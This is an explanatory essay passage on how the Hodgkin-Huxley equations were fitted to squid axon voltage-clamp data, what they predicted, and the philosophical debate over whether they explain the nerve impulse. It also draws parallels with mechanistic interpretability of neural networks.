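# Mechanism and fitted description: the Hodgkin-Huxley model and the interpretability of neural networks

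## The nerve impulse and the trained network: background

The Hodgkin-Huxley model is a set of equations for the electrical signal that travels along a nerve fibre. The Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published it in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction* (1952), using measurements they had made on a large squid nerve fibre. The equations reproduced the signal well, but Hodgkin and Huxley warned that their physical interpretation of the equations was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane". Scientists and philosophers have since argued about whether the model explains the nerve impulse or only describes it.

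A related question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs, often by building simpler models of parts of the network. They then have to decide whether such a model describes the network's mechanism or only reproduces its behaviour.

### Ions, voltage and the nerve impulse

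A nerve fibre, or axon, is a tube of salty jelly surrounded by salty fluid. The salts are present as ions, which are atoms or molecules with an electric charge, and their concentrations differ across the membrane that forms the tube's wall. For the squid, Brown (2022), in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*, uses 345 millimoles of potassium per litre inside the axon and 10 outside. Sodium is more concentrated outside, with about 450 millimoles per litre in the seawater and 72 inside the axon. Both ions carry one positive charge.

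The membrane is a thin insulator with conducting fluid on either side, which makes it a capacitor, a device that stores charge. Its capacitance in the squid is about 0.9 microfarads per square centimetre. The voltage across it, inside minus outside, is the *membrane potential*, V. Ions can cross the membrane, and any net flow of charge changes the stored charge and therefore V.

Now suppose that potassium is the only ion able to cross. Potassium diffuses outwards, to where it is scarcer. Every ion that leaves takes a positive charge with it, so the inside becomes negative, and the growing voltage pulls potassium back. At one particular voltage the two tendencies balance and there is no net flow. This is potassium's *equilibrium potential*, or Nernst potential, and at 20°C it comes to

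$$E_K = 58 \log_{10}\frac{10}{345} \approx -89 \text{ mV}$$

The same sum for sodium gives about +46 mV.

Whenever V differs from an ion's equilibrium potential E, the difference drives that ion across the membrane. How much current results depends on the *conductance*, g, which measures how easily the ion crosses, as current per unit of driving voltage:

$$I = g\,(V - E)$$

If V equals E, no current flows, however high the conductance. A resting membrane lets potassium through much more readily than sodium, so V is well below zero, though not as low as −89 mV.

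The *action potential*, or nerve impulse, is a brief reversal of this state. In 1939 Hodgkin and Huxley pushed an electrode down the inside of squid nerve fibres. Huxley (2002) recalled that they measured about −45 mV at rest and about +40 mV at the peak, whereas the theory they had learned as students predicted a rise only to near zero.

Later experiments established the sequence of events in an impulse. Current from the neighbouring stretch of fibre raises V slightly. This increases the sodium conductance, so sodium flows in and raises V further, which increases the conductance again. At about 12 to 15 mV above rest, this feedback becomes self-sustaining and produces an impulse of about the same size regardless of the strength of the stimulus. V rises towards sodium's equilibrium potential. Then the sodium conductance falls while the potassium conductance, which responds more slowly, is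 still rising. Potassium flows out and V falls, briefly dropping below its resting value.

### The squid axon and the voltage clamp

That feedback makes the impulse hard to study. Voltage determines the conductances, the conductances determine the currents, and the currents change the voltage, all within a few milliseconds and at different times along the fibre. A *voltage clamp* breaks the loop by holding V at a chosen value, and it measures the current needed to do so. George Marmont, working with the biophysicist Kenneth Cole, built the first one. Hodgkin saw their results on a visit in 1948 and had a modified version built in Britain.

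Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz (1952) described the apparatus in *Measurement of current-voltage relations in the membrane of the giant axon*. They wound two fine silver wires round a glass capillary and threaded it 20 to 30 mm down the middle of an axon. One wire recorded the potential. An amplifier compared that reading with the chosen value and sent current through the other wire to cancel any difference. Cole had used a single wire for both jobs, which distorted the larger currents because an electrode develops a voltage when it passes current. The amplifier's current had to match the current crossing the membrane, so they could measure the membrane current by recording the amplifier's.

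The advantage is easiest to see from the equation for the total membrane current:

$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + I_i$$

Here $C_M$ is the membrane's capacitance, the first term is the current that charges the capacitor, and $I_i$ is the current carried by ions through the membrane. When V is held constant, dV/dt is zero, so the recorded current is all ionic apart from a brief surge when the voltage jumps to its new level. The long wires also short-circuited the inside of the fibre, so the voltage was the same along the whole stretch under study and position could be left out of the equation. Once Hodgkin and Huxley had separated the sodium current from the potassium current, they divided each by its driving voltage to get its conductance over time, and then fitted these conductance curves.

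These experiments would not have worked in an ordinary nerve, because the glass capillary alone was 70 micrometres thick and a frog axon is only about 20 micrometres across. The squid giant axons used measured 400 to 800 micrometres. Wider axons conduct impulses faster. The squid needs this speed because the fibre triggers the muscles that expel water when the animal escapes from a predator, according to the Physiological Society's *Jet propulsion*.

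### Weights, activations and training

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its elementary unit, the *artificial neuron*, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant b, and puts the sum through a simple function f:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result, a, is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons come in *layers*, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. Weights stay fixed once training is over, whereas activations are different for every input. (The word "neuron" is a historical borrowing. A biological neuron has a membrane with ions going through it, while an artificial one is a line of arithmetic, and nothing in the comparison that follows depends on the two being alike.)

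Most current language models also contain *attention heads*. These models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a list of activations for each token. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, it scores that token and the ones before it, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from those tokens in those proportions. The mixture then feeds into later layers.

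Nobody picks the weights by hand. Training typically starts from random values and runs the network on a great many examples. For each batch of examples a program computes the *loss*, L, a single number for how far the outputs are from the desired ones (for a language model, usually the token that really came next in some existing text). Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and *gradient descent* moves each weight a small step downhill:

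$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where η sets the size of the step. The program does this over and over until the loss is low. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out the consequence: developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it.

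Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those mechanisms. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand, and makes the common comparison to reverse-engineering a compiled program. In this field, a *feature* is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image, that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that carries out a particular computation, such as combining curves into a more complicated shape.

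Sharkey and colleagues set a practical standard for success in interpretability. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

### Intervention

An *intervention* sets one variable of a system from outside and lets the rest respond. It can settle questions that observation leaves open. Two quantities may rise and fall together because both depend on a third, but if intervening on one changes the other, the second depends on the first.

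The voltage clamp is an intervention on V. Hodgkin and Bernard Katz had made a simpler intervention in 1947 by changing the sodium concentration in the seawater around a squid axon. If the peak of the impulse follows sodium's equilibrium potential, halving the sodium outside should lower the peak by 58 log₁₀ 2, or about 17 mV. Brown reports that such predictions matched the recordings except when sodium was very low.

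In a network, researchers usually intervene on an activation. A researcher might run a language model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and save the output of one attention head, then run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", replacing that head's output with the saved one. The later layers compute as normal. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that head's output matters to the answer. Setting the output to zero instead effectively removes the head, which tests whether the network can still produce the right answer without it. Neither experiment directly shows what the head computes.

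Such experiments are much cleaner in a network than in a nerve. Hodgkin and Katz lowered the sodium by diluting the seawater, which diluted the potassium too, and their axons were probably deteriorating as they worked. An experimenter can set any number in a network exactly and repeat the run with everything else the same. Sharkey and colleagues describe this degree of access and control as impossible in biological systems.

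### Describing and explaining

A *phenomenological model*, or fitted description, reproduces how a system behaves but leaves open what in the system produces the behaviour. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver uses the barometer, among other cases, to separate models that predict from models that explain. A barometer is a good guide to the weather but does not explain it, and moving the needle does not change the weather. For Craver, an explanation also covers how the system would behave under a wider range of interventions, including conditions in which the familiar pattern breaks down.

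Huxley had learned from his own work that a wrong mechanism can produce a close fit. After the first clamp experiments, he computed an action potential on the assumption that sodium and potassium crossed the membrane attached to fat-soluble carrier molecules. He adjusted the parameters to match the early clamp records, and the result was, in his words, "a good imitation of a real membrane action potential". But the carriers turned out not to exist. Their own movement would have produced a current even with nothing attached to them, and later clamp experiments showed no such current. Huxley concluded that a simulation with plausible results is no evidence that the theory behind it is correct. That may be a little strong, since a theory that could not produce an impulse at all would have been less credible.

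A mechanistic model needs more than a good fit to the data, and there are two proposals for what else it needs. Under the *parts criterion*, a model is mechanistic to the extent that its variables and dependencies correspond to real parts, activities and causal relations. Kaplan and Craver apply this criterion to models of the brain in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). Under the *generality criterion*, a model is mechanistic if it has as few hypotheses as possible and each applies to all processes or objects of the same type, as Newton's law of gravitation applies to every body with mass. The mathematician Bo Deng proposed this criterion in *Mechanistic Model to Replace Hodgkin-Huxley Equations* (2015).

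Generality and mechanistic detail don't always go together. Newton's law of gravitation is about as general as a law can be, but it doesn't specify any parts through which gravity works. An accurate list of a machine's parts, with a separate rule for each, would be detailed but have little generality.

Hodgkin and Huxley had to find equations for a nerve fibre whose workings they could not see. Anyone who has a trained network's weights can already write out every multiplication between input and output, using variables that correspond exactly to the network's actual components. But the list may run to billions of terms, and a person could read all of it without learning why the network gave one answer and not another, or what it would do with an unfamiliar question. This raises the question of what finding a network's mechanism would add to the equations researchers already have.

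## What Hodgkin and Huxley fitted, and what the fit predicted

The voltage-clamp records showed how the sodium and potassium conductances change when the membrane voltage jumps to a new value and stays there. During a nerve impulse the voltage changes continuously, so Hodgkin and Huxley needed equations that would give the conductances for any course of voltage. They had hoped to derive these equations from a physical theory of how ions cross the membrane, but no theory they could think of fitted the records, so they settled for equations that described the records. According to Brown, this still bothered Hodgkin decades later.

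Hodgkin and Huxley had little data and could not easily collect more. Brown counts 41 numbered axons, of which apparently only 19 contributed to the published papers, mostly from the summer of 1949. Some of the records came from deteriorating axons.

### The circuit

Hodgkin and Huxley treated each square centimetre of membrane as an electrical circuit with four branches side by side. One branch is the capacitor. The other three carry sodium ions, potassium ions and a small *leak* of chloride and whatever else gets through. Each of these three has a conductance and a battery, and the battery's voltage is the equilibrium potential for that branch. Currents in parallel branches add up, so the total membrane current is

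$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + \bar g_K n^4 (V-E_K) + \bar g_{Na} m^3 h\,(V-E_{Na}) + \bar g_L (V-E_L)$$

The constants with bars are maximum conductances in millisiemens per square centimetre: 36 for potassium, 120 for sodium and 0.3 for the leak. One millisiemens passes one microampere for every millivolt of driving voltage. The textbook chapter *The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the action potential* puts the resting potential at −65 mV, which makes $E_K$ −77 mV, $E_{Na}$ +50 mV and $E_L$ −54.4 mV. These potentials are working values for isolated axons, so they differ slightly from the Nernst potentials for typical ion concentrations.

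All the difficulty is in n, m and h. These are the *gating variables*, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the maximum conductance is available at a given moment. Each obeys the same kind of equation. For n it is

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha_n(1-n) - \beta_n n$$

One can read n as the proportion of some population of particles that are in the right position to let potassium through. Then 1 − n is the proportion that are not, α is the rate at which particles move into position and β is the rate at which they move out. At a fixed voltage α and β are constant, and n approaches a steady value exponentially:

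$$n_\infty = \frac{\alpha_n}{\alpha_n+\beta_n}, \qquad \tau_n = \frac{1}{\alpha_n+\beta_n}$$

Here τ is the time constant, the time n takes to cover about 63% of the distance. Hodgkin and Huxley assumed that α and β depend on nothing in the membrane's electrical state or history except the voltage at that instant. Under this assumption, the clamp records can be used to study an impulse, because rates measured at a series of fixed voltages also hold when the voltage is sweeping through them.

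### Why a fourth power

Physiologists call an upward move of V from rest a *depolarisation* and a downward move a *hyperpolarisation*. When the clamp depolarises an axon, the potassium conductance rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first. When the clamp returns the axon to rest, the conductance immediately starts to fall exponentially. A first-order equation for the conductance itself would fit the end of the rise, but Hodgkin and Huxley found that the beginning needed a third- or fourth-order one.

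Raising a first-order variable to the fourth power produces both shapes. If n rises from 0 toward 1, with time measured in units of τ, then n = 1 − e⁻ᵗ. At t = 0.1, n is 0.095 but n⁴ is still below 0.0001, so the conductance has barely begun to rise. When n falls from 1 toward 0, n = e⁻ᵗ and n⁴ = e⁻⁴ᵗ, which is also a simple exponential and has lost a third of its value by t = 0.1.

One physical interpretation is that potassium can cross only where four similar particles occupy a certain region of the membrane together. If each particle is there with probability n, independently of the others, all four are there with probability n⁴. The path opens only once all four have arrived and closes when any one of them leaves. Brown credits Huxley with the idea.

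Hodgkin and Huxley chose the exponent four partly for convenience, although it looks like a count of parts. The measured curves had more initial delay than the calculated ones, and they wrote in the 1952 paper that a fifth or sixth power might have agreed better, but that they did not consider the improvement worth the additional complication. Brown is more definite than the 1952 paper, and describes four as the power that came closest to the data.

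The sodium conductance rises and then falls while the clamp still holds the membrane depolarised. Hodgkin and Huxley considered describing this with either one variable that follows a second-order equation or two variables that each follow a first-order equation. They chose two variables because these were simpler to apply to the results. The first, m, rises quickly, and its cube gives the initial delay in the conductance. The second, h, falls more slowly and reduces the conductance, a process they called *inactivation*. In their suggested physical interpretation, sodium crosses where three activating particles are present and an inactivating one is not.

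They also measured h separately, using pairs of voltage steps. A conditioning step was followed by a test step to about −21 mV, and the size of the sodium current during the test step showed how much of the sodium system was still available. Holding the axon at −57 mV during the conditioning step produced almost no current but reduced the sodium current in the test step, while holding it at −96 mV increased that current. At rest, h was about 0.6, so about 40% of the sodium system was already inactivated.

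### Drawing the rate functions

Each potassium record gave Hodgkin and Huxley two numbers: the conductance it finally reached, and the time constant that made the calculated curve fit best. Dividing the final conductance by the maximum and taking the fourth root gives n∞. The rates then follow:

$$\alpha_n = \frac{n_\infty}{\tau_n}, \qquad \beta_n = \frac{1-n_\infty}{\tau_n}$$

At large depolarisations, the conductance seemed to approach a limit 20 to 50% above its value at 100 mV. Hodgkin and Huxley set the maximum conductance about 20% above that value, called the choice "somewhat arbitrary", and noted that they had little interest in depolarisations much beyond 100 mV.

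Next they pooled rates from several axons. The axons had been at different temperatures, so they scaled everything to 6°C on the assumption that the rates triple with every 10°C. They also shifted some values by 4 mV, to allow for the effect on the resting potential of replacing the sodium in the seawater with choline. Then they plotted the rates against voltage and looked for formulas that would pass through the points. If v is the depolarisation from rest in millivolts (the 1952 paper uses the opposite sign), these are the formulas they arrived at, in units of "per millisecond", with the value each variable takes at rest:

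| Variable | α | β | Value at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | $\dfrac{0.01(v-10)}{1-e^{-(v-10)/10}}$ | $0.125\,e^{-v/80}$ | 0.32 |
| m | $\dfrac{0.1(v-25)}{1-e^{-(v-25)/10}}$ | $4\,e^{-v/18}$ | 0.05 |
| h | $0.07\,e^{-v/20}$ | $\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-(v-30)/10}}$ | 0.60 |

Hodgkin and Huxley chose these formulas partly for physical reasons and partly for convenience. The formula for α_n was one of the simplest that fitted, and it resembled an equation that David Goldman had derived in 1943 for a charged particle moving through a constant electric field. For β_n, which is small over most of the range, they used the simplest expression that gave a reasonable fit. The resemblance to Goldman's equation was limited, because his theory in its simple form requires α and β to mirror each other, and the measured rates did not. Hodgkin and Huxley could have accounted for this by assuming that the membrane's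 structure is asymmetrical, but they thought that too speculative to be worth pursuing.

Take a depolarisation of 26 mV. The formulas give

$$\alpha_n = \frac{0.01\times 16}{1-e^{-1.6}} \approx 0.20, \qquad \beta_n = 0.125\,e^{-0.325} \approx 0.09$$

so n∞ is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.09), or about 0.69, with a time constant of about 3.4 ms. For axon 17, one of the axons behind the formulas, the fit to the record at 26 mV had given 0.728 and 3.8 ms. The gap in n looks small, but the fourth power magnifies it: 0.69⁴ is about 0.23 and 0.728⁴ is 0.28, so the general formulas put the steady conductance about 20% below what axon 17 actually showed (using that axon's own maximum). The published equations describe a kind of average axon, and no individual one has to match them exactly.

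The currents at rest provide a check on the whole set. With n at 0.32, the potassium conductance is about 0.37 millisiemens per square centimetre. The driving voltage is 12 mV, so 4.4 microamperes flow out. Sodium has a driving voltage of 115 mV but a conductance of only 0.011, so 1.2 microamperes flow in, and the leak adds another 3.2. The inward and outward currents cancel, as they must for the voltage to stay constant.

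### Letting the voltage go

Hodgkin and Huxley first compared the equations with more clamp records. The calculated currents matched those from axon 31, except that the calculated current rose too soon when the clamp held V at sodium's equilibrium potential, where no sodium current flows and the potassium current is easy to see. This happened because they had stopped at the fourth power, and a higher power would have delayed the rise more.

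Hodgkin and Huxley then calculated how the voltage would change without the clamp. In the simplest case, a long internal wire keeps a whole stretch of fibre at the same voltage, and a brief shock displaces V. After the shock the total current is zero, so any current the ions carry in charges the membrane capacitor. They calculated V in time steps as short as 0.01 ms. At each step, they found the six rates from the present V, used them to update n, m and h, and then worked out the three ionic currents and, from those, the new V.

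Hodgkin and Huxley had planned to use EDSAC, Cambridge's early computer, but it was out of service for six months, so Huxley did the calculations on a hand-cranked machine. Brown estimates that this took perhaps eight hours for an impulse in a uniform stretch of fibre and three weeks for one that travels. No reviewer could have repeated the calculations in the time available, but Cole and colleagues recomputed the uniform case on a computer in 1955 and confirmed the result.

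The calculated impulse had the right height, duration and general shape, including the dip below the resting voltage afterwards. It also had a threshold, the lowest voltage from which an impulse developed, which Hodgkin and Huxley put at about 6 mV above rest in the calculation and 8 mV in the experiment. The threshold results from the balance between inward sodium current and outward potassium and leak currents; Hodgkin and Huxley did not write it into the equations separately.

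*Conduction velocity.* A travelling impulse is harder to compute because current also flows along the fibre, so V depends on position as well as time. Hodgkin and Huxley assumed that the impulse moves at a constant speed, θ. Its shape along the fibre at one instant is then the same as its shape over time at one place, apart from a change of scale, which removes position from the equation. The equation now contains θ, whose value is unknown, so they guessed a value and computed the impulse. V went towards infinity in one direction if the guess was too low and in the other if it was too high. They adjusted the guess and repeated the calculation until V returned to rest.

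What this search settles is a constant, κ, that depends only on the membrane. It came to 10.47 per millisecond. The speed also depends on the fibre's radius a and the electrical resistivity R of the jelly inside it. Hodgkin and Huxley had measured both on the fibre used for the comparison, along with its capacitance. In centimetres, seconds, ohms and farads,

$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, a}{2 R\, C_M}} = \sqrt{\frac{10470 \times 0.0238}{2\times 35.4\times 10^{-6}}} \approx 1880 \text{ cm/s}$$

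or 18.8 metres per second. The impulse in that fibre actually travelled at 21.2 metres per second, so the calculation was about 11% low. This is probably the most impressive result in the paper. The clamp experiments had held V the same all along the fibre, and so could not have contained any information about speed.

*Refractory period.* For a few milliseconds after an impulse, an axon will not produce another, and for a while after that it produces only a smaller one. The equations reproduce this behaviour, and the variables in the calculation show why. After an impulse, h is low, so most of the sodium system is unavailable, and the potassium conductance is still high, which holds V down. In Brown's worked example, a strong second shock has no effect 5 ms after the first, when h is about 0.25, but sets off a reduced impulse at 6 ms, when h is about 0.35.

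If a current holds an axon below its resting voltage for a while and then stops, the axon often fires, even though nothing has pushed its voltage above rest. This is called *anode break*. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated the response to a long hyperpolarisation of 30 mV. The formulas in the table give n a steady value of about 0.04 at that voltage, instead of 0.32 at rest, and h a value of 0.99 instead of 0.60. When the current stops, V returns to its resting value before n and h do. For a moment the axon is at its resting voltage with almost no potassium current to restrain it and much more of its sodium system available, so the net current is inward and V continues to rise. The recorded response looked much the same, although they had no record near 6°C and had to use one made at 18.5°C, with the time scale adjusted.

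The equations also gave about the right peak conductance during an impulse. The calculated values were between 31 and 53 millisiemens per square centimetre, depending on the conditions, and the fall in membrane resistance that Cole and Howard Curtis had measured in 1939 corresponds to about 40. The calculated net gain of sodium and loss of potassium agreed well with measurements that Richard Keynes and a colleague had made with radioactive tracers. Small constant currents made V oscillate slightly before settling, both in the calculation and in the axons, although one of the two axons shown oscillated much more than the equations implied.

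Physiologists already knew about most of these phenomena. The model predicted them in the sense that Hodgkin and Huxley took every constant from the clamp records and changed none afterwards to improve the match. They added that cheating by making such changes would have been extremely difficult, because one usually cannot tell in advance how changing one equation will affect the final solution.

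### What came out wrong

Because the model lacks the potassium delay, potassium starts to flow out too early, which makes the calculated impulse slightly too short and its peak too sharp. V also spends too little time near sodium's equilibrium potential, when most of the exchange of sodium ions across the membrane takes place, so the calculated exchange is too small.

Hodgkin and Huxley could check this diagnosis with the anode-break calculation, where n starts from a much lower value and the potassium conductance therefore takes longer to start rising. If the lack of delay was to blame, that impulse should be taller and rounder at the top, with more sodium exchange, and it was.

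Hodgkin and Huxley could not explain why the calculated exchange of potassium was too large. They suspected it was linked to another anomaly: changing the potassium concentration outside the axon shifted the potassium equilibrium potential by less than the Nernst equation predicts. Another known simplification was treating the membrane as a perfect capacitor. This probably explains why the small drop in V just after a shock, seen in real axons, hardly appears in the calculation.

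The equations also cover only the short-term responses of isolated squid giant axons. A fibre that obeyed them would slowly run down, because it would gain sodium and lose potassium even at rest, and the equations include no process to reverse this. Isolated axons do run down in this way, but a fibre in a living animal must have such a process. Hodgkin and Huxley expected that at least some of the constants would have to be very different for other nerves and muscles.

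### The carriers that the records ruled out

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their model to the membrane records and also used the records to reject the carrier theory they had started with.

In the version of the carrier theory that Hodgkin and Huxley tested, each carrier has a large negative charge and can hold one sodium ion. At rest, the voltage keeps the carriers at the outer surface. A depolarisation frees them to move inwards, and negative charge moving inwards is an outward current. The inward current begins only once carriers have released their sodium inside and returned, so the theory implies a burst of outward current first.

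This was not a serious problem at first, because Hodgkin and Huxley could suppose that the carriers were few and fast, which made the outward burst too small to notice. The calculated relation between voltage and current also agreed reasonably with what they observed 0.2 ms after a step. But the timing did not fit. On his visit to Cole's laboratory in 1948, Hodgkin had noticed a delay at the start of the current, and *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* relates that he and Huxley put it down to slow electronics. Their own later records, however, also showed the sodium current taking an appreciable time to reach its maximum. To slow the theoretical current to match, they needed more carriers or slower ones, and either change made the outward burst large, but they saw no sign of such a burst.

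This ruled out the detailed mechanism Hodgkin and Huxley had assumed, but they thought it was still possible that some fat-soluble carrier takes sodium across the membrane.

The records also limited what the mechanism could be, and the inferences drawn from them fairly describe an ion channel, which nobody had yet seen. When Hodgkin and Huxley changed the sodium concentration so that the sodium current reversed direction, the current kept the same time course, which suggested that voltage, not current, controls the conductance. The conductance was also very sensitive to voltage. A change of 4 mV could multiply it by e, or about 2.7. If the conductance depended on a single electronic charge moving across the membrane, the same effect would take about 25 mV, so something with about six charges must move, or six things with one charge each. This movement produced no visible current, so there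 must be few of these charged components, and many sodium ions must cross at each active site.

### Two verdicts

In their discussion, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that the good agreement was no evidence that their equations were more than an "empirical description" of how the permeabilities change over time. They thought that equations of a very different form would have described the clamp data equally well, and would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour just as well. A few lines later, they wrote that permeability changes of the kind they had found are "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had calculated.

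These statements are about different things, although they sound contradictory and philosophers have since argued about how to interpret them. "Empirical description" applies to the formulas for n, m and h, while "sufficient explanation" applies to the claim that the impulse happens because voltage changes the permeabilities and the permeabilities change the voltage. One can be confident about that loop without knowing what lets the ions through. Replacing n⁴ with a different expression that gave the same conductances would hardly change the explanation of the threshold or the refractory period.

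### Would other equations have done as well?

The remark about rival equations was a guess in 1952, though it had some support because Huxley's carrier model had also produced a convincing impulse. Later work tests it better.

In 1960 Cole and John Moore published new measurements of the potassium current in the squid axon. According to *Enhancing the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations* (2015), these were the first independent experimental confirmation of the 1952 equations, and they also showed that n⁶ fits better than n⁴. Cole and Moore plotted the current against time with both scales logarithmic. When n starts near zero, it at first grows in proportion to time, so n⁶ grows as the sixth power of time. The exponent is the slope of the line on the plot.

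Changing the exponent also changes the calculated value of n, the proportion of particles in position. In axon 17 at 26 mV, the conductance was 28% of its maximum, which makes n equal to 0.73 with a fourth power and 0.81 with a sixth. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated this proportion from the conductance and an assumption about how many particles there are; they did not measure it. Simulations with n⁶ also worked without the leak, one of the four branches of the circuit, once the resting potential was set to its value in the living animal.

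Cole and Moore also reported that the potassium current started later if they hyperpolarised the axon before depolarising it. Simulations eventually showed that the 1952 equations imply this delay, although it had seemed to count against them. Hyperpolarisation lowers n, so n then has further to rise. For a step up to sodium's equilibrium potential, a preceding hyperpolarisation of 30 mV delays the calculated rise in current by about a third of a millisecond and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged. The equations therefore correctly accounted for an effect that Hodgkin and Huxley had not been trying to fit, even though the fourth power was not the best available.

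Using a sixth power instead of a fourth is a small change. Rosalie Hoyt's 1963 equations were a more serious alternative. In the 1952 equations, the activation variable m and the inactivation variable h respond to voltage independently, whereas Hoyt proposed that activation and inactivation are coupled. Hodgkin and Huxley had mentioned and set aside a similar option, in which the activating particles move into place and then undergo a change that inactivates them.

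The clamp records of 1952 were not enough to decide between these ideas, but a new kind of intervention later helped. In 1977 Francisco Bezanilla and Clay Armstrong treated squid axons with pronase, an enzyme that removes inactivation and leaves activation in place. They compared the sodium current before and after treatment to isolate the time course of inactivation, and found that it begins with a lag, whereas in the 1952 equations h starts to fall as soon as the voltage steps up. *The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the action potential* takes the evidence as confirming Hoyt's suggestion, and adds that inactivation itself now appears not to depend on voltage.

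Hodgkin and Huxley were therefore right that different equations could fit their data. They were probably also right that different equations could predict the impulse, since later corrections to the gating of both currents have changed its calculated shape surprisingly little. But equations that predict similar impulses can still predict different effects of disabling inactivation.

### Interpolation, prediction and mechanism

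Axon 17's records include depolarisations of 38 and 51 mV but none in between. Estimating the conductance at 45 mV from a smooth curve is *interpolation*, which any sufficiently flexible formula can do. The six rate functions contain more than a dozen adjustable constants, so their close fit to the clamp records is weak evidence for anything beyond those records.

Calculating the conduction velocity was a much riskier test. Hodgkin and Huxley had to assume that the currents add in parallel, that the rates depend only on the voltage at that moment, and that current spreads along the axon as it does along a cable. If one of these assumptions had been badly wrong, the equations could still have fitted the clamp data just as closely, but the predicted velocity would very likely have been wrong. Their success in predicting a new kind of data is therefore good evidence for those assumptions, but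 poor evidence for n⁴ over n⁶ or for an independent h over a coupled one, because the rival equations make the same assumptions and would have predicted the velocity about as well.

To know the mechanism, Hodgkin and Huxley would have needed to know what in the membrane moves when n rises, how many of these there are, and whether the process that shuts off the sodium current is separate from the one that turns it on. The clamp records put only a few limits on the answers. They could learn little more from the phenomena they went on to predict, because the calculations depended only on the conductances.

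## Mechanism as real parts: does the Hodgkin-Huxley model explain?

Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether the 1952 model explains the nerve impulse. Carl Craver denies that the equations explain it by themselves. He bases this verdict on the parts criterion, so it depends on exactly what that criterion requires.

### The mapping requirement

David Kaplan and Craver call their version of the criterion the *model-to-mechanism mapping* requirement, or 3M. Under 3M, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the components. They argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model with no plausible mapping of this kind only redescribes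 the phenomenon.

In the potassium term, $\bar g_K n^4(V-E_K)$, $E_K$ corresponds to the difference in potassium concentration across the membrane, which an experimenter can change by changing the potassium concentration of the seawater. $V$ corresponds to the separation of charge between the two faces of the membrane. The maximum conductance, $\bar g_K$, corresponds to whatever lets potassium through when all of it is open. But in 1952 nobody could identify anything in the membrane that corresponded to $n$.

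In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) treat 3M as a dividing line between models that only redescribe a phenomenon and models that reveal something about its mechanism. They deny that a model must include every detail, or that adding details always improves an explanation. On this lenient reading, the 1952 model as a whole passes easily, since it has a membrane that stores charge and separate routes for separate ions. The remaining dispute is about n, m and h, whose equations Craver calls merely phenomenological.

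3M also applies only to *constitutive* explanation, which gives the parts and activities inside a system that make it behave as it does. Siegel and Craver distinguish this from *etiological* explanation, which gives the causes that led up to something. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law helps explain the pop because it relates the gas's volume to its temperature, but it doesn't help explain why gases expand when heated, because that is what the law states. Similarly, the Hodgkin-Huxley equations can help explain why a particular axon fired when someone stopped holding it 30 mV below rest, without explaining why a membrane's conductance depends on its voltage.

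Craver justifies the demand for parts by pointing to control. In one of Daniel Povinelli's experiments, chimpanzees had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick, and the tube had a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end further from the peanut. They kept following this rule after Povinelli turned the tube over, which left the trap harmless on top. They apparently did not know why the rule had worked, so they could not tell when it no longer mattered.

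### Sketches, filler terms and how-possibly models

Craver places models on a scale of completeness. A *phenomenal* (or phenomenological) *model* is at one end and treats the system as a black box. An ideally complete description is at the other end and would be too long for anyone to use. A *mechanism sketch* lies in between, describing some parts and activities but leaving gaps. Scientists may mark the gaps with question marks or empty boxes, or cover them with *filler terms*, words such as "activate", "encode" or "process" that indicate a job but not what does it or how.

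"Channel" was once a filler term. Craver quotes the biophysicist Bertil Hille, who recalled that at meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. Craver accepts filler terms as placeholders, but he objects when people forget that they are placeholders and believe they have understood something.

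A detailed model can still be a guess. A *how-possibly* model describes parts that would produce the phenomenon if they existed and were arranged the right way. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. A *how-actually* model describes the parts that actually produce the phenomenon.

Craver offers some tests for whether a part is real. It should have a stable set of properties, and several independent techniques should detect it. Experimenters should be able to use it to change other things. It should exist under the conditions in question, not only in a contrived experiment, and it should make a difference to the phenomenon. The gating particles of 1952 did badly on most of these tests. The evidence for them came from one technique, the voltage clamp, and experimenters could manipulate them only by changing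 the voltage.

### Craver's case against the equations

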